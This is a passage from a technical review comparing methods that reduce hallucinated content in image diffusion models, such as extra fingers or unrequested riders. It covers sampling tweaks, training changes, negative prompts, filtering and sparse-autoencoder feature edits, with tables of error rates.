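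The relative reduction for hands is 78% in the pixel model but only 16% and 28% in the latent models, which are closer to Stable Diffusion. Even the pixel result is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the ordinary model's rate as 11.0% instead of 23.3%. The text-conditioned model was also trained only on hands, so its result is weak evidence about how a general-purpose generator would perform.

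Image quality usually improved along with accuracy. In the text-conditioned hand model, FID fell from 84.0 to 45.0. The latent chessboard model was an exception, with FID rising from 29.2 to 34.7. On ImageNet, the penalty raised both precision and recall in the latent model, which suggests that it didn't reduce diversity. The penalty adds computation only during training, not during generation.

For people who can't train a model from scratch, Bhosale and colleagues added a variance output to an existing latent model and fine-tuned it, which they call "variance-head-only" training. Hallucinated hands fell to 19.7% with the penalty, compared with 25.7% after the same fine-tuning without it. If the rest of the network stayed fixed, as the name implies, the score can't have become sharper, so the gain must have come from a change in the noise added during sampling.

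### Four methods on the same images

Comparing the results above is risky because the models, images and judges differ. Sobieski and colleagues reimplemented AAM, Dynamic Guidance and RODS and tested them against IQ, using the same starting noise for each method. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated images.

| Images | Ordinary | AAM | Dynamic Guidance | RODS | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
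| Hands | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 9.0 |
| Human faces | 8.2 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Animal faces | 6.9 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3 | 34.8 | 23.6 | 41.8 | 10.2 |
| Shapes | 25.8 | 55.5 | 27.3 | 30.5 | 9.4 |

IQ had the lowest error rate in every comparison, although its small lead on animal faces could be due to chance. AAM and Dynamic Guidance did not reduce hand errors here, but their own papers reported reductions of 58% and 45%. AAM also doubled the error rate for shapes.

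IQ's developers may well have tuned it better than its rivals, although they searched about 500 settings for each rival. The base models also differed from those in the original papers, and AAM and Dynamic Guidance may transfer badly to the new ones. Only two annotators, both machine-learning researchers, labelled the images. They didn't know the methods' names, but each method's picture was always in the same place on the screen, so they could have learned which position tended to have the best hands.

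How strictly people judge the images may affect the measured error rate as much as the method does. Tian, Jin and colleagues and Sobieski and colleagues used the same hand network and the same type of 40-step sampler, yet the first team found errors in 19.4% of ordinary images and the second in 29.3%. Some of that gap could be chance, but much of it is probably because the second team had a stricter standard for a correct hand.

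Score-Control, the training method, wasn't in this comparison. Bhosale and colleagues compare it with AAM and Dynamic Guidance using results copied from those methods' papers. They cite Dynamic Guidance's low recall on ImageNet, 0.23, as evidence that it causes mode collapse, where the model produces only a few kinds of image. But the Dynamic Guidance paper reports a recall of 0.26 on the same measure for the unguided model, so most of the deficit was present without guidance.

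### Suppressing activations without naming them

One method falls between these approaches and feature edits. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, change the generator's activations but don't look for features with a meaning. Their method, DUNE, keeps a running average of the activations in a deep layer:

z̄ₜ = 0.7 · z̄ₜ₊₁ + 0.3 · zₜ

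Here z is the activation, rescaled for the noise level. During the first 40% of the run, DUNE marks the values that are furthest from the average. In a transformer, it blends the marked values with their running average, and in a U-Net it scales them down.

The method needs no training and works on text-to-image models, including SDXL. Lim, Lee and colleagues report that it improves image quality and reduces hallucinations. Because it pulls activations back towards their own recent values, it should be less likely than a strong feature edit to produce out-of-distribution activations. But it can only suppress content that causes a sudden change, so it would miss a rider who takes shape as smoothly as the horse.

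### Better prompts and spare images

Users also have simpler options, the first of which is to write a more specific prompt, such as "a riderless horse in an empty field". This takes little effort, but *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* shows examples in which a more detailed prompt made the picture worse or introduced new errors.

A second option is a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. In Stable Diffusion, it usually takes the place of the empty caption in classifier-free guidance:

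ε̃ = ε(n) + s · (ε(y) − ε(n))

Here y is the prompt and n is the negative prompt. At s = 7.5, this equals 7.5 · ε(y) − 6.5 · ε(n), so the sampler moves strongly away from whatever n describes. At s = 1 the negative prompt cancels out, so it has no effect in models that run without guidance, such as SDXL-Turbo in its default setting.

The negative prompt "rider" is a natural alternative to a feature edit for removing an unrequested rider. Both require someone to name the unwanted content, but the negative prompt doesn't need an autoencoder, and a user who wants a rider can leave it out. Negative prompts are less promising for a sixth finger, because few training captions are likely to mention the number of fingers. The main comparisons for the five methods above don't include a negative prompt, so they don't show how well one would work.

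The third option is to generate several images and keep a good one. If a prompt gives a faulty image with probability h, the chance that all of N images are faulty is hᴺ. For the SDXL hand prompt, h was 0.771. IQ's slowest setting takes 6.7 times as long as ordinary sampling, enough time for six ordinary images, and the chance that at least one of them has a correct hand is

1 − 0.771⁶ ≈ 79%

A single image made with IQ had a correct hand 47% of the time. If that required IQ's slowest setting, a user willing to look through six images would be more likely to get a correct hand without IQ.

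Automatic filtering depends on the judge's accuracy, but a judge too inaccurate to measure a small improvement can still be a useful filter. Filtering with the imperfect judge from the earlier worked example would discard 17% of the images and lower the share with unrequested objects from 10% to 2.4%.

The variance filter works much less well on images of hands, where discarding 10% of the images removed 9.2% of the hallucinations, about the same as discarding images at random. HEaD+, described earlier, reduces the computation needed for filtering by stopping bad runs partway through, but it checks only for missing objects.

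Filtering can also improve training. Bhosale and colleagues generated 15,000 playing cards at a time, added the valid ones to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. The error rate fell from 8.0% to 1.1% between the first and sixth rounds. This method requires a reliable check for errors, which exists for playing cards but not for most pictures.

### How feature edits compare

The table compares these options with edits to sparse-autoencoder features.

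| Method | Kind of error | Data or retraining | Must someone name the content? | Side effects | What it reveals about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature edit | Chosen objects, styles or attributes | Activations to train an autoencoder | Yes | Artifacts; loss of requested content | Which features carry the content, but not why it appeared |
| AAM | Structural | Training images for the detector | No | Slower generation | Early self-attention affects the error |
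| Dynamic Guidance | Structural; some omissions in the text version | A trained classifier, or two ready-made models for text | No, but someone must choose suitable classes | Some classes become too common; may add details | Some errors are blends of classes |
| RODS | Structural | None | No | Takes nearly twice as long | Which steps are unstable |
| IQ | Structural | None | No | Takes 1.4 to 6.7 times as long | Which pixels contribute most to a high LID |
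| Score-Control | Structural | Retraining or fine-tuning | No | Occasionally worse FID | Some support for the smooth-score theory |
| Specific prompt | Unrequested content and omissions | None | Yes | Can cause new errors | Whether vagueness contributed |
| Negative prompt | Unrequested content | None | Yes | Not measured here | Very little |
| Generating and filtering | Anything the judge can recognise | None, if a judge exists | Usually | Discarded images | How much depends on the seed |

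The first column shows why a ranking would be misleading. AAM, Dynamic Guidance, RODS, IQ and Score-Control are all designed to keep the model within its training distribution. That distribution already includes horses with riders, so these methods aren't designed to remove the rider. IQ might even make riders more common, since it pushes pictures towards the peaks of the learned distribution, and a typical photograph of a horse may well include a rider.

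Feature edits can target a rider, but to target a sixth finger, someone would first have to find a feature that separates it from the other five. Among the sampling methods, IQ has the best evidence for hands. The joint-diffusion training described earlier also lowered the rate of wrong finger counts, but nobody has compared it directly with IQ.

Feature edits offer a more specific explanation than most of the alternatives. If turning down one feature removes a hallucinated rider but an equally strong edit to an unrelated feature doesn't, the first feature is probably part of how the model draws riders. A successful negative prompt shows only that the model responds to the word.

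No known study has tested a sparse-autoencoder edit on the same hallucinations as any of the five methods, a negative prompt or simple filtering. Studies have also not compared Score-Control directly with IQ, or any of the five methods with a negative prompt.
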